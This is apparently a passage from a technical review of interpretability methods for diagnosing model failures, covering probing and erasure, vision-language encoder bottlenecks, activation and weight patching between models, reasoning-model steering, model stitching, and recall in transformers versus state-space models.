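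Iterative nullspace projection erases more of the information. The researcher fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another probe to what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. The removed directions span a subspace, which the researcher then deletes from the running model. As a control, Jiang also deleted random subspaces of the same size.

On parity and rearrangement, the models lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and design, but at most 3.9% when random subspaces were removed instead. The exception was Mamba on parity, where the loss averaged 46% and varied widely between runs. In one of those runs, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, barely above guessing, but did not reduce the model's own accuracy. That model apparently didn't need the linearly readable version of the answer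 at that layer.

However, the erasure was often incomplete. In seven of the ten combinations, some runs reached Jiang's limit of 100 directions before a new probe fell to chance. In one of the recurrent networks, a new probe still read parity with 86% accuracy, although the network itself had lost nearly all of its ability. By Jiang's argument, a loss like this cannot prove that the model needed the information, because much of it was still there. The evidence is cleanest for Mamba-2, where new probes were close to chance on both tasks after erasure and the models lost 97% and 98% of their accuracy above chance.

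Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models from 2023 on parity and tested them. Pythia-160M lost 71% and Mamba-130M lost 89% after erasure, compared with less than 3% when random subspaces were erased. Larger models seem to store the information in more places. Erasure reduced performance to chance in only 4 of 16 runs across these models.

Tests of this kind have another weakness when the model is failing, because there is little accuracy left to lose. Yoshida and colleagues replaced the activations at readable positions in a model with an average, then did the same at random positions. For questions about a node's shape, the targeted replacement lowered accuracy by up to 56 points more than the random one. For questions about an arrow's direction, the effects of the two replacements never differed by more than 2 points. The model's answers about direction were already no better than guesses,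 so this result cannot show whether it used the readable information. A more useful test for a failing model is to supply the information in a form that its later parts can use and check whether its answers improve.

### Charts

Vision-language models have become the main test case for this method. They usually have three parts: a vision encoder that turns image patches into vectors, an adapter that converts these vectors into a form the language model accepts, and the language model itself, which writes the answer. Developers often train the encoder and the language model separately before joining them, so the connection between them is a plausible cause when the whole system fails.

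Tartaglini and colleagues tested three such models on their scatter plots: LLaMA-3.2 11B (2024), LLaVA-OneVision 7B (2024) and InternVL3 14B (2025). They asked the models for the number of points, the position of a point, the distance between two points, the highest or lowest point, and the mean. Average accuracy was 55% for LLaMA, 55.7% for LLaVA and 69.3% for InternVL. Probes recovered the objects' positions from all three vision encoders with 100% accuracy.

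The averages cover five tasks and the probes only one, so the probes are best compared with the models' own lists of coordinates. LLaMA listed the coordinates correctly 91% of the time on the simplest plots but only 20% on crowded ones. LLaVA's best score was 60%, and it also fell to 20%. InternVL stayed near 100%. In LLaMA and LLaVA, the encoder held much more information about position than the output showed, but InternVL had hardly any such gap. InternVL still scored 0% at counting 16 points, so this failure must arise after the positions have reached the language model.

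Probes inside the language models gave results consistent with this. In LLaVA, probe accuracy dropped sharply once the information entered the language model and never recovered. In LLaMA, it rose from layer to layer but never reached the encoder's level, while in InternVL it stayed fairly high.

The researchers then gave the models the correct coordinates as text. Accuracy improved substantially for LLaMA and LLaVA, which shows that their language models could do much of the remaining work once they had the positions. InternVL's accuracy changed little. However, the coordinates made all three models worse at judging overall patterns, such as whether two variables are strongly correlated, in plots with 16 to 128 points. A long list of numbers may be a poor substitute for whatever the models normally use on such questions.

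### Colour grids

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grid2Matrix*, gave models a grid of coloured squares and a number for each colour, and asked them to write out the grid as numbers. With three colours, guessing gets about 33% of the cells right. Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) got 71% right on a 4-by-4 grid and 35% on a 12-by-12 grid. InternVL3.5-8B (2025) transcribed 62% of the 6-by-6 grids without a mistake, but none of the 9-by-9 grids. A small convolutional probe, which reads neighbouring patches together, recovered every cell of 32-by-32 grids from both models' vision encoders.

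Zhang and colleagues call this gap "digital agnosia", after the neurological condition in which patients see an object but cannot recognise it. They also tested two proprietary models from 2025, which they could not probe. GPT-5-mini transcribed 97% of 6-by-6 grids perfectly but no 9-by-9 grids. Gemini-3-Flash transcribed 97% of 9-by-9 grids perfectly but no 20-by-20 grids, although it got 88% of the individual cells right at that size.

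The two open models' errors may come from writing a long output rather than from the connection between vision and language. Errors became more common towards the right and bottom of the grid, which the models write later, although the last few rows were often somewhat better. The researchers suggest that the models lose track of their position as they write. A probe avoids this problem because it predicts all the cells at once. Asking the models for one named cell at a time would test this explanation.

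Comparing different sizes of the same model gives evidence that doesn't depend on a probe's training. The 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL have the same type of vision encoder, and probes read both encoders equally well. On 12-by-12 grids, the larger version got 62% of cells right and the smaller version got 35%. The improvement therefore probably comes from the language model.

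### Arrows in diagrams

The evidence from diagrams is weaker. Yoshida and colleagues tested models, mainly Qwen3-VL 8B, on simple diagrams of five labelled nodes joined by arrows. Qwen3-VL 8B named a node's colour correctly 95.5% of the time. It was right 53.9% of the time when asked which way an arrow pointed, and 55.9% when asked whether a path led from one node to another through a third. Guessing gives 50% on both of these questions. Qwen2.5-VL 7B (2025), Gemma 3 4B (2025) and LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023) did no better on arrow direction.

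Yoshida and colleagues report that a linear probe can read these properties from the activations. They count a probe as successful if it beats chance at its best position in the image or text. In the vision encoder, the probes for properties of arrows and paths stayed close to chance, and they describe arrow direction and paths as "poorly captured by linear probes".

Choosing the best position also inflates the score. With 200 test diagrams and two possible answers, a probe that guesses has a standard error of about 3.5 points at each position. If there were 100 independent positions, the best would score about 59% by luck. The inflation is probably smaller here, because neighbouring positions are not independent and these probes could also answer that the arrow was absent. Still, a score slightly above 50% is little evidence that the model has information it fails to use.

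On a set of flowcharts, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on arrow direction was 50.0%. A model that always gives the same answer would get this score on a balanced test, whatever information it has. A simple first check would be to count how often Qwen3-VL gives each answer.

### Following the information through the model

Chandhok and colleagues placed probes at three points: after the vision encoder, after the adapter and at the output of the language model. Four of their models have a language model that writes answers. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 date from 2023, and LLaVA-NEXT from 2024. They also tested three older models without one: CLIP and ALBEF, from 2021, and CoCa, from 2022. The table gives four of their results, as percentages:

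| Task and model | Probe after encoder | Probe after adapter | Probe on language model's output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds and bird species, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 92.1 | 88.0 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| Everyday objects, InstructBLIP 7B | 98.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 70.0 |
| Counting one to four objects, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Above, below, left or right, LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.5 | 49.0 | 72.6 | 74.0 |

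The first two rows point to different faults. For breeds and species, the information passes through the adapter almost intact, but a probe can no longer read most of it at the language model's output. For everyday objects, a probe can still read the answer at InstructBLIP's output, but the model often fails to write it. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to weaker training in following instructions. A larger language model helped only partly with dog breeds. The 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NEXT named 49% correctly, compared with 31% for the 7-billion version, while probes on their encoders scored about 90%.

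On spatial questions, the written answers were better than the probes on the encoder. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder captures spatial arrangement badly and that the language model makes up for some of the loss. But the language model can get the arrangement of objects in a particular image only from the encoder. A language model without access to the images scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing. LLaVA-1.5 scored 74%, so the encoder must have captured much of the arrangement in a form that the probe missed. The probe probably missed it because the researchers averaged the vectors of all patches before training the probe, which discards much of the information about where each object was. An investigator who relied on this probe would have wrongly blamed the encoder.

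### When the language model compensates

A model can also work despite a poor encoder. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* by damaging the encoder. They used two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 (2023), BakLLaVA (2023) and the smaller TinyLLaVA (2024). The models had to identify part of an animal or person, such as a cat's ear. This is hard to do from the ear's patches alone, so the model has to combine them with the rest of the image.

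The researchers didn't train a probe. They applied the language model's own output layer to its activations at the ear's patches and noted the rank $r$ of the word "ear" in the vocabulary $V$. The score was

$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log |V|},$$

which is 1 if the right word comes first. The average was around 0.8 or higher in the intact models. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words and word pieces, 0.8 means that the right word ranks about eighth.

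They then blocked attention between the ear's patches and the rest of the image. Blocking it in the language model alone had little effect, which suggests that the encoder normally combines the patches. Blocking it in both parts made the score collapse. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the score largely recovered as the information passed through the language model, though less so in TinyLLaVA. The language model could therefore combine the patches itself when the encoder had not.

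This result means that a weak encoder does not necessarily explain a wrong answer, because the language model may compensate for it. The adapter is also unlikely to be losing such detail in general, since the language model can reconstruct it from individual patches. However, the study measured the rank of a word at the image patches, not whether the model answered questions correctly. Names of body parts are also common in text, while dog breeds were rare in LLaVA-1.5's training on images, so a language model may compensate only for the kinds of detail it has learned to use.

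### A broken link or a lack of training

A gap between probe and answer may also arise because researchers train the probe on labelled examples of the task but usually test the language model without such training. Each of the chart probes also handles only one object, so it doesn't have to interpret the words "red square". If the language model could read the positions just as well after the same training, the connection would be carrying them adequately. The fault would still lie after the encoder, but it would come from the model's training, and more examples would fix it.

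Chandhok and colleagues' probes of the language model's output partly answer this objection. They were trained in the same way as the encoder probes but scored only 30% on breeds and species, compared with 92% for the encoder probes. Lack of training for the probe's task therefore cannot explain why the information is harder to read at the output, though it may explain why the language model did not preserve it. Only 0.17% of the 665,000 examples used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 concerned dog breeds, and Chandhok and colleagues blame this shortage. They also averaged the output over all tokens, which may have hidden some of the remaining information, as averaging seems to have done for spatial arrangement in the encoder.

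Tartaglini and colleagues tested the objection by fine-tuning their three models on up to 100,000 examples. Average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.7% for LLaMA, from 59.4% to 77.9% for LLaVA and from 67.1% to 85.9% for InternVL. A lack of training therefore accounts for a large part of the failure. The researchers argue that it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because no model came close to 100%, and they suspect a limit in the architecture. But the perfect probe scores were for positions alone, and the averages include questions such as which curve fits the data best, so the averages don't show how much of the remaining error comes from reading positions.

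A more direct experiment would freeze the encoder and train the rest of the model on the probe's task, using the same labelled examples and held-out test positions. Freezing matters because training can change what the encoder represents. Zhang and colleagues found that a probe read 75% of the cells in a 32-by-32 grid from the original encoder behind Qwen3-VL-8B, and all of them from the encoder after the developers had trained it as part of the full model.

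If the trained model matched the probe, the original gap would have come from a lack of supervision. Training the adapter and the language model separately would then show which had to change. If training the adapter alone were enough, the language model could already use the positions but had been receiving them in an unsuitable form. If the trained model's accuracy instead levelled off well below the probe's as examples were added, a limit in the adapter or the language model would be the more likely explanation.

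## Transplanting activations and weights between models

Training part of a model on a probe's task shows what that part can learn, but it also changes the model whose failure needs explaining. A transplant from a donor into a recipient leaves the rest of the recipient alone, and researchers can measure how much of the difference between the two disappears:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{v(\text{target with transplant}) - v(\text{target})}{v(\text{reference}) - v(\text{target})}.$$

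The numerator is the insertion effect. The share is 1 if the transplant makes the target match the reference model, and negative if it makes the target worse.

A transplant is easiest to interpret when the donor and recipient are closely related. Within one model, a copied vector means the same thing in both runs, but two separately trained networks may store the same information along different directions, so a vector that is useful in one can be noise in the other. The closest case is back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer to an earlier one in the same model on the same prompt.

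### The same model on another prompt

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used prompts made of three-word patterns. In one version, the third word repeats the first, as in "cat dog cat", and the model must complete a new pattern that begins, for example, "pen cup". Gemma 2-2B, a small language model from 2024, got 17% right after one example and 99% after ten.

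Earlier work had found three groups of attention heads that do this task. Abstraction heads convert the words into variables, induction heads predict the next variable, and retrieval heads turn that variable back into a word. Wessel copied the heads' activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one example or none. In prompts without examples, Wessel could copy activations only for the induction and retrieval heads, because the abstraction heads have no examples to process. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

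| Patched heads | One example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| All available groups | 87.5 | 56.0 |
| Induction heads only | 70.5 | 31.0 |
| Induction heads only, donor prompt with different words | 54.0 | 23.0 |
| Retrieval heads only | 67.0 | 17.5 |
| Random heads outside the groups | 9.0 | 0.5 |

Patching randomly chosen heads doesn't help. The donor and target prompts normally have the same answer, so the patch might only transfer that answer. To test this, the donor prompt can be written with none of the target's words, so that it can supply the rule but not the answer. Accuracy still rose to 54% and 23%.

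Wessel ran this control only on the induction heads, so some of the 87.5% and 56% may come from answers that the retrieval heads transferred. Wessel argues that transferring the answer would have raised accuracy to 99%, but a patch to a few heads could also transfer it weakly. The size of the word-independent part varies between models. Donors with different words worked as well as matched ones in Llama 3.1-8B, but had almost no effect on this rule in Qwen 3-4B with no examples.

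A prompt with no examples doesn't specify which rule applies, so 1% accuracy there is hardly a failure. The same prompt produced one answer with a donor that followed the first rule and another with a donor that followed the rule "repeat the second word". The experiment shows that the later heads work once they get the right input, which is what an investigator who suspects an upstream fault needs to know.

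A patch also deletes the state it replaces, and the deletion alone can improve the output. In *Copying Before Suppression*, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters tends, early in its training, to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "John". Its logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the repeated one, averaged −0.75. Replacing the model's state at the second "John" with the state from a prompt that had a new name there raised the difference to +0.20. Replacing the state with random noise of the same magnitude raised it to +0.17, so nearly all of the improvement came from destroying the old state.

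Wessel also tried a cruder transplant called a function vector, which is the sum of the average outputs of 29 heads on prompts with ten examples. Adding it to the residual stream at layer 12 on prompts with no examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%, while a random vector of the same size gave 0%. When Wessel also ablated the retrieval heads, accuracy was only 13%. The vector carried the rule in both cases, but without the retrieval heads the model could rarely use it to produce the correct word.

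Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get this result. At its natural strength, the vector raised accuracy only to 2%, and at 100 times that strength the gain mostly disappeared. The experiment shows that later heads can respond to this direction, but not that a signal of ordinary size would have been enough.

### Another checkpoint of the same run

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Two checkpoints from one run share a design and a history, so a head in one has an obvious counterpart in the other. *Copying Before Suppression* uses such pairs to explain why Pythia models do worse than chance on the Mary and John task for part of training. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name on only 31.7% of prompts, although it was still getting better at predicting text in general. By the end of training, it was nearly always right.

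One possible cause is that heads that copy the repeated name develop early. The researchers selected harmful heads on one set of prompts. On other prompts, they replaced each head's output with its average over sentences where no name repeats. This raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. In a separate test on the 160M model, replacing the selected heads raised it by 1.09, while replacing any of 200 control sets of heads with similar attention and output raised it by at most 0.06.

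The other possible cause is a missing suppressor. At the end of training, the head that does the most to favour the right name does so by lowering the score of the repeated one. At the low point in the 160M model, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John", but a thousand steps later it gave 85%. The researchers copied the head's final query, key, value and output weights into the same head at the low point and left everything else unchanged.

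| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference at the low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| With the mature head inserted | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
| Share of the gap closed | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |
| Accuracy with the mature head inserted | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Gain from inserting the head | 1.60 | 2.58 | 1.53 |
| Loss from removing it at the end of training | 2.66 | 1.76 | 1.59 |

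The last two rows report both an insertion effect and a removal effect for the same head, which researchers rarely measure together. In the 160M model, removal had the larger effect, which suggests that the head works better alongside other mature parts. In the 410M model, insertion had the larger effect, so other mature parts can probably do some of the same job. The comparison is rough because removal replaced the head's output with an average, while insertion overwrote an immature head.

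The inserted head had to work with the early model's own activations, and it still lowered the wrong name's score on many prompts. The early model therefore almost certainly supplied most of what the head needed to find the repeated name, so a missing input is not the main problem for this head.

Whether the dip comes from copying or from missing suppression depends on the reference checkpoint. At its low point, the model lacks a suppressing head that it has by the end of training, but it also has harmful copying heads that it lacked slightly earlier, when it performed close to chance. Adding the suppressing head or removing the copying heads improves its answers, and the paper describes the dip as a temporary imbalance between the two. Training did not remove the copying heads, at least in the released 160M model, where they later became useful. The recovery coincided with the suppressing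 head's growth. This training history makes the transplant better evidence than it would be if the researchers had compared only two finished models.

### Activations from a fine-tuned sibling

A fine-tuned model has the same architecture as its base model and mostly similar weights. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-7B and two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and ended with a sentence to complete, such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B answered 66% correctly, well above the 14% expected from guessing among the seven objects, and both fine-tuned models answered 82% correctly.

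In Llama-7B, 72 attention heads were enough to reproduce the full model's 66% accuracy. Some find the position of the right object in the list, others pass this position to the end of the prompt, and the value fetchers attend to that position and copy the object. When the researchers ablated all other heads in the fine-tuned models, the same 72 heads, with the fine-tuned weights, reached 73% and 72%. Fine-tuning had kept the mechanism and added to it.

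To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran the same prompt through a sibling and through Llama-7B, then replaced the output of one group of heads in Llama-7B with the sibling's. They call this cross-model activation patching. Patching the value fetchers brought Llama-7B up to the siblings' 82%. Patching the heads that pass on the position also helped considerably. The method might not have worked, since fine-tuning could have changed the directions in which the siblings store information.

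The complete recovery from patching the value fetchers is only weak evidence of where the improvement arose, because these heads come last in the chain and output the object's name. If fine-tuning had improved only the first step, the sibling's value fetchers would still have received better positions and fetched the right object more often, and patching their output would have transferred the full improvement to Llama-7B.

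### Activation scores and weight scores

Copying the weights of a component instead of its activation avoids this problem. The component then has to do its work on the recipient's own inputs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compare the two methods on pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. For a base model $B$ and a tuned model $T$, let $B^{a}_c$ be the base model running with component $c$'s activation from $T$, and let $B^{w}_c$ be the base model with $c$'s weights from $T$. The two restoration scores are

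$$E_a(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{F(B^{a}_c, x) - F(B, x)}{F(T, x) - F(B, x)}\right], \qquad E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{F(B^{w}_c, x) - F(B, x)}{F(T, x) - F(B, x)}\right].$$

Both are shares of the gap, averaged over prompts $x$. $F$ measures how closely the model's state at one chosen layer and position matches a direction that stands for an instruction, such as to answer in capital letters. It does not measure accuracy. To find the direction, the researchers took the tuned model's activations on prompts with the instruction, subtracted its activations on the same prompts without it, and averaged the differences.

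The scores can differ. For example, suppose an early neuron detects the instruction with strength $u$ and a later head passes the signal on with strength $w$, so that $F = uw$. In the first case, tuning raises $u$ from 0 to 1 and leaves $w$ at 1. In the second, tuning raises both from 0.2 to 1, so $F$ rises from 0.04 to 1.

| | $E_a$ | $E_w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only the neuron changed: neuron | 100% | 100% |
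| Only the neuron changed: head | 100% | 0% |
| Both changed: neuron | 17% | 17% |
| Both changed: head | 100% | 17% |

When only the neuron changed, the head gets a perfect activation score because its output in the tuned model contains the neuron's signal. The head's weights are the same in both models, so copying them does nothing. When the neuron and the head both changed, copying either one's weights alone closes little of the gap because both changes are needed. The low weight scores would therefore be a poor reason to dismiss either component.

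The results for instruction following resemble the first case. In Llama-3.2-3B, on the capital-letters task, attention heads in the middle layers had the highest activation scores, while the components with high weight scores were more often neurons in early MLP layers. Ablating a few of the heads with high activation scores badly damaged performance, but giving the base model their tuned weights recovered little. Giving it the tuned weights of the early neurons with high weight scores recovered much more, which is partly to be expected because the researchers had ranked the neurons using the same operation.

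Sun and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons supplied input to each of the 20 heads with the highest activation scores. On the capital-letters task, these neurons overlapped with those found by weight patching by 51% on average, and by 78% for the best-matching head. The average overlap across all six tasks was 35%. The heads therefore seem to relay a signal that comes partly from the neurons found by weight patching.

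The contrast between heads and neurons may be exaggerated, though. The researchers copied all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output weights, because several heads can share the same keys and values. If tuning had improved a head's keys or values, the improvement would show up in its activation score but not in its weight score.

Testing every neuron is also slow. On the 3B model it took about 25 hours, and on a model with 13 billion parameters about 20 days. Sun and colleagues therefore use an estimate based on gradients,

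$$F(B^{w}_c, x) - F(B, x) \approx \sum_{p \in c} \Delta\theta_p \,\frac{\partial F(B, x)}{\partial \theta_p},$$

where $\Delta\theta_p$ is the change that tuning made to weight $p$. It takes seconds. Of the 1,000 neurons with the highest exact scores, the estimate found 80% in the 3B model but only 49% in the 13B model.

### Steering a base model towards a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, and developers produce them from base models in two main ways. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own solutions and training rewards the successful ones. In distillation, the model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) asked what each kind of training adds to the base model. They call their method constructive model diffing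 because they try to rebuild the difference between the base model and the reasoning model from simple parts.

A small sparse autoencoder sorts the sentences of a reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories. Each category has its own vector, trained so that adding it to the base model's activations makes the base model more likely to predict the token the reasoning model would write next.

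The base model then solves new problems while the reasoning model processes the same text. When both models predict the same next token, the base model writes it without steering. Otherwise, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's activations, and the matching vector steers the base model. At this stage, the reasoning model contributes only the timing of the steering and the choice of category, and the base model produces the text.

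On three sets of mathematics problems, the steered base models closed an average of about 76% of the gap to the RL-trained models. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for distilled models, although the individual results they list average about 8.5%. The figure was about 20% for QwQ-32B, which was trained by imitation and then RL.

The average shares give equal weight to gaps of very different sizes. The highest, 107%, comes from a model with half a billion parameters and a gap of under 10 points. Three reasoning models built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, allow a fairer comparison. The table shows accuracy in percent on MATH500, a set of competition problems:

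| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model's score | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3% |

The gaps are almost the same size here, and the RL-trained model still stands out.

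Venhoff and colleagues ran controls on two RL-trained pairs, for which the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Picking the category at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the steered models do worse than the base models. Steering at random positions made the smaller model slightly worse than its base, while the larger one still closed 28% of the gap.

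These controls show that the trained vectors matter, but not that the base model could have reasoned its way to the answer given only good timing. Disagreement between the models also signals that the base model may be about to make a mistake. A control that made the base model write its second choice wherever the models disagree, without any vector, would help show how much this signal helps on its own. However, there were few vectors, and they acted on only 5% to 12% of tokens in the RL-trained pairs, so they had little room to pass on whole solutions.

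Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation teaches it new steps. The claim about RL has better support. A large recovery is possible only if the base model supplies most of the capability, but a small one has several possible causes. The researchers acknowledge that their method may have failed to find good vectors for the distilled models. With the vectors it did find, larger base models closed 15% to 20% of the gap, while the two smallest closed essentially none. Either the larger models already have more of the steps, as the researchers suggest, or they are just easier to steer.

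### Separately trained models

Activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions in models of different sizes, so a researcher can't simply copy a vector from one to another. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that a capability corresponds to a direction that a linear map can carry from one model to another, which they call the Master Key Hypothesis.

To find the direction for step-by-step reasoning, they ran a donor model on the same questions with two prompts. One asked only for the final answer, and the other also asked the model to think step by step. The average difference between the activations is the direction. To translate it, they recorded both models' activations on a shared set of questions and reduced each set to its $k$ strongest directions, which gives two tables of numbers, $\hat X_S$ for the donor and $\hat X_T$ for the target. They then solved

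$$W^\star = \arg\min_W \|\hat X_S W - \hat X_T\|_F^2.$$

$W^\star$ is the linear map that brings the donor's activations as close as possible to the target's. The researchers used it to translate the direction and added the result to the target's activations at every layer. The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems:

| Target and donor | Answer-only prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Answer-only prompt with direction |
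|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B, from 14B | 9.2 | 64.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen1.5-14B, from 7B | 16.0 | 77.3 | 74.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, from 2B | 3.0 | 66.6 | 60.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, from 9B | 5.8 | 13.3 | 9.5 |

The direction helped a lot where a different prompt would also have helped, but it helped very little in Gemma-2-2B, where prompting could not help much either. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that their method brings out abilities that are dormant in the target model but cannot add missing ones.

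The 2B Gemma model solved at most 13.3% of the problems, yet a direction taken from it raised the 9B Gemma model's score from 3.0% to 60.1%. The direction can't have transferred an ability the 2B model barely had. It seems to have acted more like an instruction to reason at length, and the steered models did write longer answers. An investigator who saw only the 9B model's improvement might have concluded that the model lacked step-by-step reasoning and that the transplant provided it.

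In a second experiment, all the models already had a step-by-step prompt, and the direction came from the difference between a base model and its post-trained version. Transferring the direction from Qwen3-4B raised the Qwen3-14B base model's score on one mathematics test from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the post-trained 14B model's 67.8%. However, the post-trained 14B model scored below the post-trained 4B model on all four tests, so something about the test conditions probably lowered its scores and made it easier to beat. The base model's average gain of 6.4 points across the four tests is better evidence that the 14B model had some ability that the prompt alone had not brought out.

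Each of these donors comes from the same model family as its target, and the developers probably trained both on similar data. Balasubramanian and colleagues also report gains when the donor and target come from different families, but describe those experiments as preliminary.

### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching joins whole sections of two networks. The researcher takes the early layers of network A and the later layers of network B, freezes both, and trains a small connecting layer $S$ between them:

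$$\hat y = B_{\text{late}}\big(S(A_{\text{early}}(x))\big).$$

If the combined network does well, researchers often infer that A's early layers represent the same information as B's. An investigator might use stitching to locate a fault. If the target's early layers work with the reference model's later layers, the fault would seem to be in the target's own later layers.

The inference is unsafe because $S$ is trained on the correct answers. Suppose B classifies handwritten digits, and each digit has a particular kind of vector that B's later layers recognise. If A's activations fall into ten groups that match the ten digits, $S$ only has to map each group to a vector that B classifies as the right digit, whatever the activations originally represented. Smith and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Functional alignment can mislead*. They successfully stitched networks trained on different tasks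 and kinds of data, and even clusters of random noise, into image classifiers.

A stitched network can therefore succeed because the connecting layer supplies the missing step. This is more likely if the layer is large or is trained on many labelled examples. One check is to train the same layer on the early layers of an untrained network. If that also works, the original success is weak evidence about the target. Another check is to fit the layer by matching activations, without using the correct answers. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted their map this way, although they tuned settings such as the strength of the direction on separate development questions.

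The adapter in a vision-language model is a connecting layer of this kind. If retraining only the adapter repairs the model, the old adapter may have failed to pass on the encoder's information, or the new one may have learned to do part of the task itself.

### Reading successes and failures

A successful transplant shows that the rest of the target can use what the donor supplied. In the early Pythia checkpoint, the later layers could act on the suppressing head's output, so a fault in those layers can't fully explain the wrong answers. Success doesn't show that the target had nothing in that role before, or that the transplanted part contains the whole ability. Random noise improved one model nearly as much as a real donor did, and a direction taken from Gemma-2-2B was far more useful in a larger model than in Gemma-2-2B itself.

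A failed transplant shows less than a successful one. If the task needs two parts and the target model lacks both, inserting one of them does little. Wessel's function vector, for example, looked almost useless with the retrieval heads ablated, and an investigator who had seen only that version of the model could have concluded that the vector did not contain the rule. A transplant can also fail because the target model stores information in other directions, or because another component cancels the new signal.

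The investigator can test some of these explanations by inserting the same part into a copy of the reference model that lacks only that part. If the part works there but not in the target, the part is sound and the obstacle lies in the target's other components or in the match between the two models. To test the match, the investigator can transplant something that both models already use, such as the direction for a simple instruction. If that also has no effect, the first transplant's failure is not evidence about the capability.

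When the two models have the same design, the investigator can also insert larger and larger sets of components. This must eventually restore the capability, because copying all of the reference model's weights makes the target identical to it, so the useful question is how small the set can be. Sun and colleagues found that 5% of the heads and neurons, chosen by their weight scores, recovered a substantial part of instruction following, whereas no single early neuron accounted for it. Success isn't guaranteed when the models have different designs. A Mamba model has no attention heads to overwrite with a donor's weights, so researchers have to add one, for instance by replacing an SSM head with attention.

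## Comparing architectures: recall in transformers and state-space models

State-space models such as Mamba have no attention heads, and they are worse than transformers at retrieving information from earlier in a text. The missing attention is therefore the obvious explanation. An SSM has only its fixed-size state $s_t$, which it updates at each token $x_t$:

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t.$$

A state-space model's output is $C_t s_t$, where $s_t$ is the model's state, plus a term that depends only on the current token. Jelassi and colleagues showed that to copy a random string, a model needs a state that grows in proportion to the string's length.

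But a Mamba layer differs from a transformer layer in other ways, any of which could affect recall. Before the SSM, it applies a short convolution, which blends each token with the few tokens just before it. It also has a gate that scales its output, and the standard design has no MLP layers.

### Associative recall

Researchers often study this problem with an artificial task called associative recall. The model reads a list of keys and values, then sees one of the keys again and has to give its value. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, give this example:

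A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

The next token should be 3. Looking up a name in a phone book is the same task with longer keys and values. The model has to associate each value with its key, then retrieve the right value. In a transformer, a previous-token head associates the values with their keys, and an induction head retrieves the right one.

An SSM's output at position $i$ is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, where token $j$ has the weight $C_i A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1} B_j$. Researchers can read these weights much like attention weights, and they call each separate set a head.

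### Gather and Aggregate heads

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, looked for the parts of large pretrained models that perform retrieval. They began with MMLU, where a model has to find the letter of the right answer. For comparison, they used six tests of factual knowledge and common sense that score the full text of each answer instead of its letter.

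They removed the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer with 32 layers, one after another from the end. Scores on the knowledge tests fell steadily, while the MMLU score stayed high until the removal of one particular layer made it collapse. The researchers kept the smallest model that still did well, which had 18 layers. Removing and restoring each of its layers in turn showed that MMLU depended heavily on both of the last two, layers 16 and 17 (counting from zero). They then removed all but one attention head from each of these two layers, and tested what happened without the remaining heads. The table shows accuracy in percent:

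| Heads left in the last two layers | MMLU | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Head 22 in layer 16 and head 24 in layer 17 | 66.3 | 39.1 |
| Only head 24 in layer 17 | 24.4 | 39.2 |
| Only head 22 in layer 16 | 25.6 | 39.2 |
| Neither | 25.6 | 39.2 |

Disabling either head reduces MMLU accuracy to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, so the ability requires both heads. Removing the head in layer 16 lowers the score by 42 points, but adding it to a model with neither head does not raise the score.

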